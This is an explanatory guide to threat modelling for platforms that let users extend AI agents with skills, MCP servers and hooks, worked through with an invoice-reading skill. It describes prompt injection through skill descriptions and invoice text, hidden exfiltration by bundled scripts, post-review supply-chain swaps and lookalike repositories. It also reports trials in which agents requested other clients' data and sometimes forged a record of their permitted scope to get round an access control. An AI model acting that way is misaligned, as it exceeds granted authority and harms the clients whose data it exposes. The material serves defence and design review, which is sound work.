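# Threat modelling for platforms that let users extend AI agents with custom code

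## What is an agent extension, and why does the platform need a threat model?

An agent extension is anything that someone other than a platform's maker adds to an AI agent. Common forms are skills, plugins, tool servers and hooks. Extensions let an agent do jobs its maker never planned for by giving it text to follow, code to run, or both. Since the agent usually has access to somebody's files, accounts and networks, a platform that accepts extensions also gives strangers a possible route to that access. Threat modelling means working out what those strangers could do and which parts of the design should stop them, ideally while the design can still change.

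An agent is a large language model inside a program that lets it act. The model produces only text, some of which consists of tool calls, structured requests such as a search of the mailbox for attachments from March. The runtime, the software around the model, carries out each request, applies any permissions that exist and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next step. The model's only input is its context window. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026), a study of attacks on the agent OpenClaw, describes that window as system instructions, tool descriptions, injected guidance and conversation history joined end to end. The model therefore receives text from the platform's maker, the user and an extension's author in a single stream.

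### The invoice skill

Suppose a company hosts an agent for small businesses and connects it to each customer's mailbox, file store and payments API (an interface through which software can send money). A bookkeeper who is tired of retyping suppliers' bills searches a registry (a site or index from which people install extensions) and finds a skill called invoice-reader. She installs it even though she has never heard of its developer.

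She now has a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published definition of the format, requires the folder to contain a file named SKILL.md and allows it to include scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. SKILL.md starts with a short header containing a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow the header in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on format. For invoice-reader, they might tell the agent to find PDF attachments whenever the user asks about bills, run the bundled script on each one, and list the supplier, amount, bank account and due date.

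The agent loads a skill in stages so that it reads only what it needs. At startup, the runtime loads only the name and description of every installed skill, roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a fragment of one). When the bookkeeper asks which bills are due this week, the model compares her request with those descriptions and, if invoice-reader looks relevant, reads all of SKILL.md. It opens the other files only if the instructions call for them. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the post in which the AI company Anthropic introduced the format, notes that a skill can bundle an effectively unlimited amount of material because the model never has to read all of it.

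*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the script then runs in a runtime such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SKILL.md contains a command with blanks, which the model fills in from the user's request or from outside content. The runtime executes the completed command on the user's machine with the user's privileges, and copies the output and any error messages, but not the script's source code, into the context window. Anthropic counts this as a benefit, since its PDF skill can extract a form's fields without the model reading either the script or the PDF. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a risk in the same design, which is that the agent acts on a result without seeing what produced it. If invoice-reader's script had also copied the file store to its author's server, the agent would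 still have received just the list of bills.

Besides skills, users can extend agents with MCP servers and hooks. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. Connecting M applications to N tools could previously take M × N separate integrations, but with a common protocol each application and each tool needs only one. An accounting firm might run an MCP server with a tool that takes an invoice number and returns the invoice. A hook is a command that the runtime runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session, without any decision by the model. *Trojan's Whisper* highlights hooks that run at startup, because they can place guidance in the agent's context before the user types anything.

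A plugin is a package that may bundle skills, hooks and MCP servers. OpenAI has used the word for two different things. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023–24 were remote web services. The packages described in OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation combine skills, MCP servers and an optional user interface. According to OpenAI, they first appeared in March 2026 in its coding agent Codex.

### Three designs compared

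The developer of a ChatGPT plugin wrote a manifest, a machine-readable list of web operations and the type of each parameter. The model could build requests only to those operations, and the code behind them ran on the developer's servers. Few people used plugins, and OpenAI closed the system to new conversations on 19 March 2024 and shut it down on 9 April. MCP kept the typed calls but let servers run on the user's machine. Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and published as an open standard that December, used prose instead of a typed interface, so anyone who could write a page of instructions could publish a skill.

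Li and colleagues compare the three designs along nine dimensions. The ones that matter most to a platform's designer come out like this:

| | ChatGPT plugins (2023–24) | MCP (November 2024) | Agent Skills (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On the provider's servers | On a remote server, or as a local process on the user's machine | In a managed environment or on the user's machine, depending on the runtime |
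| Interface | Typed manifest | Typed tools, with prose descriptions that the model also reads | Free prose |
| Do declared permissions bind? | Yes: the model cannot reach an operation outside the manifest | Partly: they limit what an agent may call, but not what the server touches while it works | No: the optional field that names tools has no required effect |
| What one approval covers | One conversation | The server from installation on; any check before each call is up to the client | Every later session and action, even after the content changes |
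| Review before publication | Required | None | None in the major community marketplaces |

On Li and colleagues' four-step scale, from "mitigated" to "critically exposed", ChatGPT plugins get the best mark on every security dimension. Agent Skills get one of the two worst marks on each of the four properties that the format itself determines. Li and colleagues overrate the old plugins in one respect. They credit them with a clean separation of data from instructions because a plugin's response could not add to the operations available to the model. That is true, but the model still read the response as text, and a sentence in it could steer the model towards an operation that another enabled plugin offered.

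Two rows of the table, review and isolation, depend more on the platform than they appear to. Review depends on the registry, not the protocol. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* describes a review that MCP-based apps must pass before OpenAI lists them, although MCP itself doesn't require one. Isolation depends on the runtime. The same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses running code can reach) on Anthropic's hosted API, but runs with the local user's full privileges under Claude Code unless the user turns on Claude Code's isolation modes.

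Declared permissions are in a worse state. The specification's allowed-tools field is experimental, and support for it varies. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code applies it when authorising tool use, while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents does not read it. The developer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified", citing this field as one example. Red Hat recommends the field as a way to limit which tools an agent can use. But the specification describes the listed tools as "pre-approved to run", which sounds more like permission to use them without asking than a ban on using others. A platform that relies on the field should check which of the two its runtime implements.

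Li and colleagues write *A* for the set of all actions open to the agent and *D* for the subset that a skill's author declares. For invoice-reader, *D* is reading PDF attachments and listing what they contain, while *A* also includes sending mail, deleting files and making payments. The format doesn't confine a skill to *D*, so the skill can also take any action in *A* \ *D* unless the runtime blocks it. *D* is the skill's declared scope, and the skill's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through the agent. Privilege escalation means gaining authority beyond what somebody knowingly granted. One old route to it is the confused deputy, a program that an outsider induces to use its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf.

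A sandbox alone does not solve the problem, because a skill's author is not required to state what the skill needs. Li and colleagues point out that without this information, neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given sandbox is restrictive enough.

### What goes into a threat model

Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit the rest thoroughly, reading the bundled files and paying particular attention to code dependencies. This is sound advice for a programmer, but the bookkeeper can't follow it. The problem is also widespread. Li and colleagues cite a scan published in January 2026 that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. A vulnerability doesn't prove malice, but somebody with more time and expertise than the average user has to think about the problem, and the platform's maker is the obvious candidate.

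NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a system, an application or a piece of data. The result is often just a diagram and a list of things that could go wrong, with a decision about each. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal Microsoft article, distinguishes three terms that people still confuse. A threat is a potential occurrence with an undesirable effect, a vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is an action an intruder takes to exploit the vulnerability.

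NIST defines an asset as anything that has value to a person or organisation. The bookkeeper's assets include the invoices, the mailbox, the money in the account and her firm's reputation with its suppliers. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reprints a definition of an adversary as a person, group, organisation or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to.

The invoice skill has at least two plausible adversaries. One is the skill's author, or a thief who has taken over the author's account. Li and colleagues assume that this person can publish under any name and can change a skill after users have installed it, but cannot alter the model or force anyone to install anything. Version pinning, which fixes an extension to one exact reviewed version, usually by a cryptographic hash, prevents such later changes. The other adversary is a dishonest supplier who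 controls only the text of an invoice. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, also covers this case, in which a hostile document leads the agent to misuse a harmless skill. The supplier uses prompt injection, which is text that a model reads as material for its task but that contains instructions it then follows.

A trust boundary is a point where data, instructions or control pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. The supplier's text crosses one when it enters the context window, and the author's script crosses another when the runtime starts it. A full data-flow diagram of the platform would show more crossings. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines the term as the principle that a system should restrict access to the minimum necessary for the task. Invoice-reader needs to read some attachments, but it does not need the payments API. The principle matters most for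 the payments API because a payment may be an irreversible action, meaning one whose effects neither the platform nor the user can undo.

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises the work around four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Shostack's advice to focus a threat model on the current piece of work suits most software, but it fits an extension platform less well because the platform's product is the combination of parts. He objects to rephrasing the opening question as "What are we building?" because, he argues, it invites a team to reopen the whole system, including finished parts. He is also wary of colleagues who look for threats that arise only from the combination of parts, since the wider the view, the smaller the share of the analysis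 anyone can act on. On an extension platform, however, the mailbox and the payments API may each have passed review years ago, and a new skill can join them in a way that neither team considered.

Shostack lists four possible answers to the third question: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The platform could eliminate a risk by never letting third-party skills touch payments, though it would lose a feature. It could also accept that a script will occasionally misread an amount. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* phrases the last question as whether the team did a "good enough" job, which is a gentler standard for people new to threat modelling.

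### STRIDE, applied to the invoice skill

"What can go wrong?" is hard to answer without a set of categories to start from. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of OpenClaw's source code, warns that listing threats by intuition risks both gaps and overlaps. It starts instead from STRIDE, the six categories of threat that Kohnfelder and Garg proposed in 1999. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* explains each category in a short phrase, and the invoice skill has a threat in each.

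| Category | Plain meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger publishes invoice-reader under a name one letter away from a well-known accounting firm's |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | The script swaps the bank account number in its output, and the agent pays the wrong party |
| Repudiation | Not owning up to an action | The log shows only that "the agent" made a payment, so nobody can prove whether the user, the skill or an invoice prompted it |
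| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | The script sends copies of the invoices to its author |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | The instructions keep the agent rereading the same invoices until the customer's usage budget runs out |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | A skill that the bookkeeper installed to read invoices gets the agent to pay one |

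*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists the runaway bill as "denial of wallet". It classifies the slow manipulation of an agent's plan over many turns as tampering, although nobody has altered a stored file. Another analyst might well choose a different category, but that hardly matters as long as the threat is on the list. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) examines an MCP system component by component and identifies a case that a team could easily miss. A configuration file inside a code repository connects a developer's agent to an attacker's server as soon as the developer opens the project, because the system doesn't request consent before connecting.

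In their 1999 text, Kohnfelder and Garg assumed that elevation of privilege did not apply to desktop applications, because the operating system kept privileged and unprivileged users apart. That assumption no longer holds. An agent's runtime is often a desktop application, but the boundary that matters now is between what the user may do and what the user's skill may do. An operating system that treats both as the same user cannot enforce that boundary, so the runtime, or an isolation layer that the platform adds beneath it, must enforce it.

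### Where packages and browser extensions stop being a guide

Security teams have long experience with third-party code, and some of it applies to agent skills. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* identifies five points of exposure when an agent runs a skill and traces two of them to ordinary software packages. Skills are less well protected than packages even at these two points, because developers publish them without the lock files, update bots and automated checks that mature package systems use to keep out versions with known flaws.

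The other three are specific to agents. Unlike an ordinary package, a skill can carry an attack in its prose as well as its code, so *SoK* treats a malicious code skill as an ordinary supply-chain attack and a malicious prose skill as a form of prompt injection. Prose is also harder to inspect. A scanner can search invoice-reader's script for network connections, but it can do much less with an instruction to include the supplier's past correspondence for context, which might be a useful feature or the first step in a theft. Finally, there is no standard defence at run time. Database programmers stop the comparable attack, SQL injection, with prepared statements, which keep the command separate from the values, but Red Hat notes that no similar control reliably separates data from instructions in a prompt.

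Skills also differ from browser extensions and packages in when they are used. A browser extension's code runs at events its developer specified, under permissions the browser enforces, and a package's function runs when a program calls it. An agent loads a skill when its language model selects it as relevant, based on a description the skill's author wrote. Li and colleagues observe that an attacker can word this description so that the model selects the skill in the most valuable contexts. If invoice-reader's description claimed to cover everything to do with money, the agent might load it while the bookkeeper was asking about payroll. Reading the folder beforehand would reveal that wording, but not everything the agent would do with the skill, since that depends on future requests.

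## Where do the trust boundaries run, and who stands on each side?

The bookkeeper's new skill comes from a stranger, reads mail from other strangers and runs beside a tool that can send money. A data-flow diagram helps a team work out which of these people can reach what. It shows the system's parts, arrows for the data moving between them, and the trust boundaries those arrows cross. The platform could put a check at every crossing, so the team can go through the finished diagram and ask whether each crossing has one.

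### Drawing the invoice example

Shostack + Friends' *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0* defines five symbols. A rectangle is an external entity, meaning a person or code outside the team's control. A rounded rectangle is a process, a pair of parallel lines is a data store, an arrow is a flow of data, and a dashed box is a trust boundary. Every element needs a label. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* also counts a data store outside the team's direct control as an external entity, so the bookkeeper's mailbox, which her mail provider runs, is a rectangle.

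Salesforce advises beginners to start with one entity, one boundary, one process and one data store, and to connect them. For invoice-reader, the drawing can grow like this:

1. Draw the skill's publisher, the runtime and the installed copy of the skill, with a boundary between the publisher and the other two. Then insert the registry. Its operator is neither the publisher nor the platform, so the single boundary becomes two.
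2. Take the model out of the runtime and draw it as a separate process. Text crosses a boundary on its way into the model, and a tool call crosses another on its way out.
3. Draw the script as a process too. It starts life as a file in the skill's folder, but once it is running it can open files and connections without the model.
4. Add the customer's accounts (mailbox, file store and payments API) and the supplier, who can put text into the mailbox by sending an email.
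5. Add anything that outlasts the session, such as memory files and settings.
6. Copy the whole drawing for a second customer and look for elements that the two copies share.

In the plain-text version below, square brackets stand for external entities, round brackets for processes and braces for data stores. A number marks each place where an arrow crosses a boundary.

```
[Publisher] --1--> {Registry} --2--> {Installed copy}

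|

v
[Bookkeeper] <------------------------> (Runtime) ---3--> (Model)

|     <--4---
            +--------------------+----------+-------+
            6                    7                  |
            v                    v                  v
   [Customer accounts]    {Memory files}        (Script)
            ^                                    |    |
            |                                    5    6
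       [Supplier]                                v    v

{Host files}  [Outside servers]

- - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - 8 - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -
              Another customer: the same elements again
```

| | Boundary | What crosses | Who controls it | Check that belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publisher to registry | The skill's folder and every update | The publisher, or whoever holds the publisher's password | Proof of identity, and a review of the content |
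| 2 | Registry to installed copy | The folder, plus any packages its script downloads | The registry and the packages' owners | Comparison with the exact version somebody reviewed |
| 3 | Text to model context | Descriptions, instructions, script output, invoices | The publisher or, for an invoice, the supplier | A record of where each text came from |
| 4 | Model to tool call | The name of an action and its arguments | The model, under the influence of everything it has read | A test of both against a policy |
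| 5 | Script to host machine | File reads and writes, new processes | The script's author | A sandbox |
| 6 | Host to network and outside accounts | Data, messages and payments going out; replies coming in | Whoever wrote the script or steered the tool call | A list of permitted addresses, and credentials that fit the task |
| 7 | This session to later sessions | Memory files, settings, edited skills | Any process that can write to them | A separate permission for such writes |
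| 8 | One customer to another | Cached data, logs, database rows | The platform, unless it lets the model choose | A customer identity taken from a signed credential |

A diagram like this describes one deployment. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, treats the environment as part of the threat model, because two people with the same model and runtime can have different sandbox policies, credentials, memory and local instruction files. For example, a read-only file policy can stop an attack on one person's system that works on the other's.

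### From the publisher to the context window

The publisher controls everything in the folder that goes to the registry, but a skill can also run code from outside that folder. *Agent Skills Threat Model*, by the security company SafeDep, describes a script that depends on an outside package without fixing its version. The package is harmless when reviewers look at it, but its owner can later publish a hostile version, which the script's launcher then downloads and runs. Nothing checks that the code that runs is the code somebody reviewed, and pinning the package to one version adds that check. On the diagram, such a script needs an extra arrow from a public package index straight to the script, bypassing the skill registry.

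The skill's text reaches the model in three stages, each with its own weakness. The name and description load at start-up and usually go into the system prompt, which holds the platform's standing instructions. Li and colleagues point out that this happens before the user types anything, even if she never uses the skill. An attacker who puts a hostile sentence in the description therefore only needs the skill to be installed. This makes the header more dangerous than the instructions, so a reviewer who only skims it may miss the greater risk.

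Li and colleagues write the decision to activate a skill as a function *r*(*q*, *m*), which equals 1 if the model judges a skill with name and description *m* relevant to the request *q*. They say the skill's author controls both inputs, which overstates the problem, since *q* comes from the user. The author does write *m*, though, and nothing in the format checks it against what the skill does. When *r* = 1, the skill's instructions, which are the body of SKILL.md, enter the context window. They are typically under 5,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*.

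The Agent Skills guide for runtime developers makes two suggestions about this stage that carry security risks. It advises runtimes to keep a skill's instructions intact when they shorten a long conversation, because an agent that loses them halfway through works badly without any visible error. This also preserves hostile instructions, which may outlast the user's own earlier messages. The guide also notes that a runtime that rereads SKILL.md at each activation picks up any edits made since the last one. This is convenient for skill developers, but the text in use may differ from the text the bookkeeper approved.

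The model turns to files and scripts last, when the instructions call for them. A reference document enters the context window as text. The model normally sees only a script's output, but it could read the source with the same file-reading tool it uses for SKILL.md. A platform could require this before the first run, although it would not reveal code that the script downloads later.

The model receives all of this text in a single stream. The Agent Skills guide suggests wrapping a skill's instructions in tags, so that the model can distinguish them from the rest of the conversation and the runtime can find them again. But the model processes the tags as more text, and may follow an instruction regardless of its label. To track a text's origin dependably, the runtime therefore needs to keep its own record and check it when the model requests an action.

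### From the context window to a tool call

*SoK* treats the model as an untrusted generator of code, whose output the platform must validate before executing. It also places the model's weights in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. These positions are compatible because an attacker who could alter the weights would control every session, but a model with unaltered weights can still make a harmful tool call after reading a malicious invoice.

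In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a skill's text reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file. They searched the source code of 11 open-source agents for paths from skill content to such operations. For each path, they generated a plausible SKILL.md containing a unique marker and ran the agent. They counted a vulnerability only if the marker appeared in the operation's arguments and the operation had an observable harmful effect. They found 104 vulnerabilities, of which 49 let a skill inject commands, 27 disclose files, 22 modify files, five make network requests and one inject program code.

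The agents ran with permissive settings and all used the same model, so the total is weak evidence of how vulnerable a carefully configured installation would be. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks on the eight agents with configurable approval settings, which accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities. Under the strictest usable settings, 31 of the 89 could still be exploited, because some execution paths bypassed the approval policy and some policies didn't cover the operation. Both are gaps in the check between the model and the tool call, and a team can look for them by listing every route to each operation.

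An attack's success also depends on how the text arrives. When Wang and colleagues pasted the same instructions into the chat as an ordinary message instead of installing them as a skill, only 33 of the 104 attacks worked. They attribute much of the gap to how runtimes present installed skills. OpenClaw, for instance, instructs its agent to read the matching SKILL.md and follow it.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule for this boundary. Skill text may reach an operation that uses the agent's authority only if the runtime has validated the text for that operation, the user has consented to that class of use, or the text's origin is still known at the point of enforcement. The origin condition is too weak. Knowing that a command came from a skill protects users only if a rule uses that fact to restrict the command, and OpenClaw has a setting that does the opposite by automatically trusting programs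 bundled with an installed skill.

OpenClaw's maintainers might dispute many of the 24 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues found in their agent. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the project closes without action reports of attacks that rely on prompt injection alone, without bypassing a policy, a login or a sandbox. There is some logic to this, because a skill is meant to tell the agent which commands to run. When Wang and colleagues installed 633 real skills, 743 of 2,963 test runs used the same paths as the attacks, though this does not mean the skills were malicious. Closing those paths would break many useful skills, so a platform has to check the arguments instead, such as the command, file or payee.

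### Scripts, networks and outside accounts

Once invoice-reader's script is running, the policy on tool calls no longer applies to it, and the script can read whatever the user can read. This boundary needs a sandbox that gives the script only the PDF it has to process and a place to write its result.

The product determines whether the script can then send anything out. According to Anthropic, skills on the Claude API run in a container with no network access and cannot install packages while running. In Claude Code, they have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer, and on claude.ai their access depends on settings. If a team tested invoice-reader on the API and then deployed it in Claude Code, the container that had blocked network access during testing would no longer be there.

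The payments API needs particular care because the script may also be able to reach it, not just the model. Payments are expected to go through the model, whose requests the runtime can examine. But Li and colleagues note that environment variables, the settings a program inherits when it starts, commonly hold keys and passwords for several services. If the key to the payments API is among them, the script can call the API directly, and the check on tool calls never runs. The platform therefore has to keep the key away from the script as well as restrict what the model may request.

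### Later sessions and other customers

Some agents read standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. A skill that can write to these files can change the agent's behaviour even in sessions that don't use the skill, and Li and colleagues conclude that removing a malicious skill is not enough to repair the damage. MITRE (2026) raises the same concern in its investigation of OpenClaw, whose third-party skills run with the agent's full privileges and can write directly to persistent memory. Invoice-reader has no reason to write to persistent memory. For skills that need to, the runtime should require a separate permission and record which skill wrote each entry, so that someone can remove the entries later.

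Customers of a hosted platform can also affect one another through the resources they share. *MCP-38* lists several ways: a host reuses one context window for two users, keeps credentials in shared memory, runs two customers' components in the same sandbox, or lets one customer's administrators read logs containing another's data. The remedy in each case is to separate the shared element or clear it between customers.

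A subtler failure can occur when one person works for several customers. Suppose the bookkeeper uses one login for five client firms. Each tool usually takes the client as a parameter, and the service checks that her login covers that client. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Deputy* that this check fails to protect the clients when a language model fills in the parameter, because text in an invoice can influence which client the model names. The request still passes the check because her login covers all five. In 41 trials with a plausible pretext for reading another client's data, agents made the request 26 times, and the service granted it every time.

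Baig and colleagues fix this by removing the parameter and taking the client from a signed credential, so that no tool call can make the request. This works only if the agent cannot tamper with the credential. In 12 of 56 trials, agents got round the new interface by forging a writable record of their permitted scope. Even a protected credential does not stop an agent from confusing two of the bookkeeper's own five clients, because the fix was designed to confine a session to the clients its user may see. To prevent this too, a platform should issue her a credential for one client at a time.

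### What installation grants

Li and colleagues' sets *A* (the actions open to the agent) and *D* (those the skill declares) make it possible to compare what the bookkeeper agreed to with what she handed over. For a hosted agent that reads invoices, a shortened *A* might contain nine actions:

| Action in *A* | In *D*? | Needed for the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Read PDF attachments | Yes | Yes |
| List their contents for the user | Yes | Yes |
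| Run the bundled script | No | Yes |
| Read other messages | No | No |
| Send mail | No | No |
| Overwrite or delete stored files | No | No |
| Make a payment | No | No |
| Connect to an outside server | No | No |
| Write to the agent's memory files | No | No |

*D* has two members, so *A* ∖ *D* has seven. The bookkeeper read a description that covered two actions, but the format let the skill direct the agent to take all nine. Li and colleagues call this mismatch between what a user approves and what the skill may then do the consent gap. The approval also doesn't distinguish between reading a file and deleting one. Li and colleagues cite a demonstration from December 2025 in which a skill advertised as a GIF converter downloaded and ran ransomware. Its users would have approved file conversion, and nothing checked the skill's later downloads and file writes against that description.

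The person who consents to a custom skill may not be the person it affects. When one member uploads a skill to the Claude API, it becomes available to everyone in the same workspace, so a colleague can run invoice-reader without having seen its description.

Enforcing *D* exactly as written would not be a good policy either. Invoice-reader has to run its script, which the description omits, so a runtime that blocked all of *A* ∖ *D* would disable the skill. Blocking none of it would leave six unnecessary actions open. The set worth enforcing is the three actions in the right-hand column, and somebody has to work out that set for each skill.

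The notation is also limited because it records which actions a skill may take, but not whether its output is accurate. If the script prints the wrong bank account number, its only action is still listing an invoice's contents, which is in *D*. The bookkeeper may then approve the payment herself.

### The parties to model

Six parties can cause trouble on this diagram, and two of them mean no harm.

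| Party | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious publisher | Write every file in the skill, change it after installation, register packages that the script will fetch, inflate download counts | Alter the model or force anyone to install the skill |
| Hijacked publisher | Do the same under a trusted name, and reach everybody who has already installed the skill | Get past a sandbox that would have held the original skill |
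| Careless developer | Leave an opening, such as a script that passes text from an invoice into a command | Close it for users who never update |
| Author of a document | Place text in the model's context whenever the agent reads the document | Edit the skill, or receive stolen data without an outgoing channel |
| Another customer | Use a valid account, send crafted requests, install skills | Forge a signed credential |
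| The agent, acting in error | Choose the wrong tool, invent an argument, create a faulty skill | Use a tool or credential that the runtime withholds |

Estimates of how common careless developers are depend heavily on what counts as carelessness. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) searched 15,452 repositories for MCP servers in which untrusted data could reach a sensitive operation, and confirmed 118 such paths in 87 servers, well under one per cent of the repositories. Zhuang and colleagues cite an audit in which experts found at least one risk in 301 of 541 skills, a far higher rate. The audit counted both weaknesses, such as a missing approval step, and signs of deliberate malice, whereas *Unsafe by Flow* counted only confirmed data paths. The audit's figure is a reason to inspect skills, but it doesn't mean that an attacker could exploit half of them.

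An attacker who writes a document often depends on someone else's carelessness to get the agent to read it. Li and colleagues surveyed 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, referred to outside sources of instructions that there were no grounds to trust. Whoever controls such a source can give the agent instructions directly. A dishonest supplier doesn't need anyone to be careless, because invoice-reader is built to read suppliers' documents.

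Other customers deserve more suspicion on an extension platform than on an ordinary hosted service. Baig and colleagues assume that an attacker can control everything the model reads and can send any request, but cannot execute code on the server. The assumption about code execution fails on a platform that runs customers' skills on shared machines, because any customer can upload a script and only the sandbox separates it from other customers' data.

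The adversaries include the agent itself, although it has no motive. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) includes the case in which an agent, through error or somebody's manipulation, writes a new skill, registers it and starts to use it. The effects can be the same as those of a malicious skill, and the installation bypasses the publisher and the registry. Baig and colleagues explain why testing cannot rule out such errors. The agent holds more authority than any one request needs, may act differently on identical inputs, and receives instructions and data through the same channel. A thousand successful trials put an upper bound on the failure rate, but they do not prove that the agent will send the next payment to the right supplier.

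### OpenClaw's five boundaries

OpenClaw's maintainers have published a draft threat model for their agent, which people typically reach through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenClaw's *Threat Model* lists 37 threats and arranges them according to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It also names five trust boundaries, which line up with the invoice diagram only in part:

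| OpenClaw's boundary | Controls it lists | Nearest match in the invoice diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Channel access | Device pairing, lists of permitted senders, login | None |
| Session isolation | A session key for each agent, channel and sender; tool policies; transcripts | One customer to another, in part |
| Tool execution | A sandbox, or approvals for commands on the host; blocks on forbidden network addresses | Model to tool call, script to host, host to network |
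| External content | Tags and a security notice around fetched text | Text to model context, for documents only |
| Supply chain | Version numbers, automated scanning, a minimum age for publishers' accounts | Publisher to registry, registry to installed copy |

The first row shows that the invoice diagram lacks a boundary between the bookkeeper and the runtime. OpenClaw's maintainers had to think about who may speak to the agent, because anyone with the right phone number can try to message it. A hosted platform has the same problem as soon as a customer adds the agent to a group chat, so it should draw a ninth boundary there. OpenClaw's diagram also comes with chains of threats that cross several boundaries. One starts with access to a chat channel, continues through prompt injection and a search for financial tools, and ends in fraud. A review that examines each boundary separately could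 miss this sequence.

The invoice diagram gives more detail about what happens after installation. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a later version of the draft, describes how skill code flows from the registry to the agent and lists moderation and scanning as the protections on that flow. It acknowledges that no sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's own privileges, and it lists signed updates and version pinning as unfinished work. There is also no boundary between one session and the next, although the draft includes threats that persist across sessions. OpenClaw uses "session isolation" to mean keeping conversations with different people apart.

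By design, OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, the component that authenticates users and routes their messages, so no boundary separates customers on the same gateway. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority. The session key selects a conversation but does not authorise anyone to read it. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read every other session on the same gateway. OpenClaw's guidance is for companies that host several customers to run a separate gateway for each. That advice is also right for the bookkeeper's platform if it builds on OpenClaw.

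The later version of the draft lists only 22 threats, although both versions are numbered 1.0. The identifiers it drops include those for financial fraud, data destruction and poisoning of the agent's memory, which all matter to a firm whose agent can pay bills. The draft lists approvals as the control on commands that run on the host, but according to the project's trust-model page, these commands run without approval prompts by default for a single trusted operator. A team that borrows OpenClaw's diagram should check each control against its own installation's settings.

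## How do hostile extensions reach users, and what do review and version pinning stop?

The bookkeeper picked invoice-reader from a registry page that showed a name, a description and an install count. The page didn't show who was behind the skill, and there was no guarantee that its files would be the same a month later. Registries try to make up for this with review and version pinning. A person or program reviews each skill before the registry lists it, and pinning should give every user the exact version that was reviewed. Attackers got past both in 2026, often by waiting until the review was over.

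### How attackers get a skill installed

Attackers can distribute hostile extensions by imitating a trusted project. According to Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, someone created a GitHub organisation on 2 July 2026 whose name closely resembled that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. It held a full copy of Paperclip's source code, including its skills. Three days later, the copied skills were being installed from Vercel's skills.sh registry. They were still identical to the originals, so even a careful reviewer of the skill files would have passed them. On 11 July, the operator added a setup document that led agents to download and run a program for stealing passwords and keys. That same day, the skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list.

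The main SKILL.md files still described ordinary tasks. The hostile instructions were in the setup document, which the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip, so a reviewer who read only SKILL.md would have missed them. Zenity noticed the skills on 1 August, three weeks after they turned hostile. The same operator had also put two hostile packages on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, where defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. They were probably faster mainly because more people watch PyPI than the skill index, since the attacks used much the same password-stealing program.

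By 2 August the counters for this family of skills totalled more than 1.7 million installations. This isn't a count of people, because many of the skills referred to one another and had shared a repository (the folder of source code behind a project), so one user could add to several counters. Zenity doesn't know how many victims there were. But the bookkeeper would have seen the large total and might reasonably have taken it for a recommendation.

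A publisher can also buy popularity. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports an experiment by the security company AIR, which built a harmless skill, got it past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by its own account, reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraces the skill's path through GitHub. AIR had placed it in popular marketplaces and advertised it. The skill sent the agent to a web address for the rest of its instructions, and AIR changed the content there after the reviews were over. The skill's own files stayed the same, so scanning them again would have found nothing new.

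An outside web address cited in a skill can become harmful without the skill's developer intending it. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found 349 skills citing placeholder domains, the made-up web addresses programmers use in examples, which now redirect some visitors to scams. The skills' developers didn't own these addresses. Unpinned software packages create the same problem, as in SafeDep's example.

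Attackers can also take over a skill that people already use. *Plugin4Shell*, a September post by AIR mainly about a flaw in pinning, reports 925 skills in use that attackers had taken over, or could have, through the skills' repositories. AIR puts the number of affected agents at 134,000.

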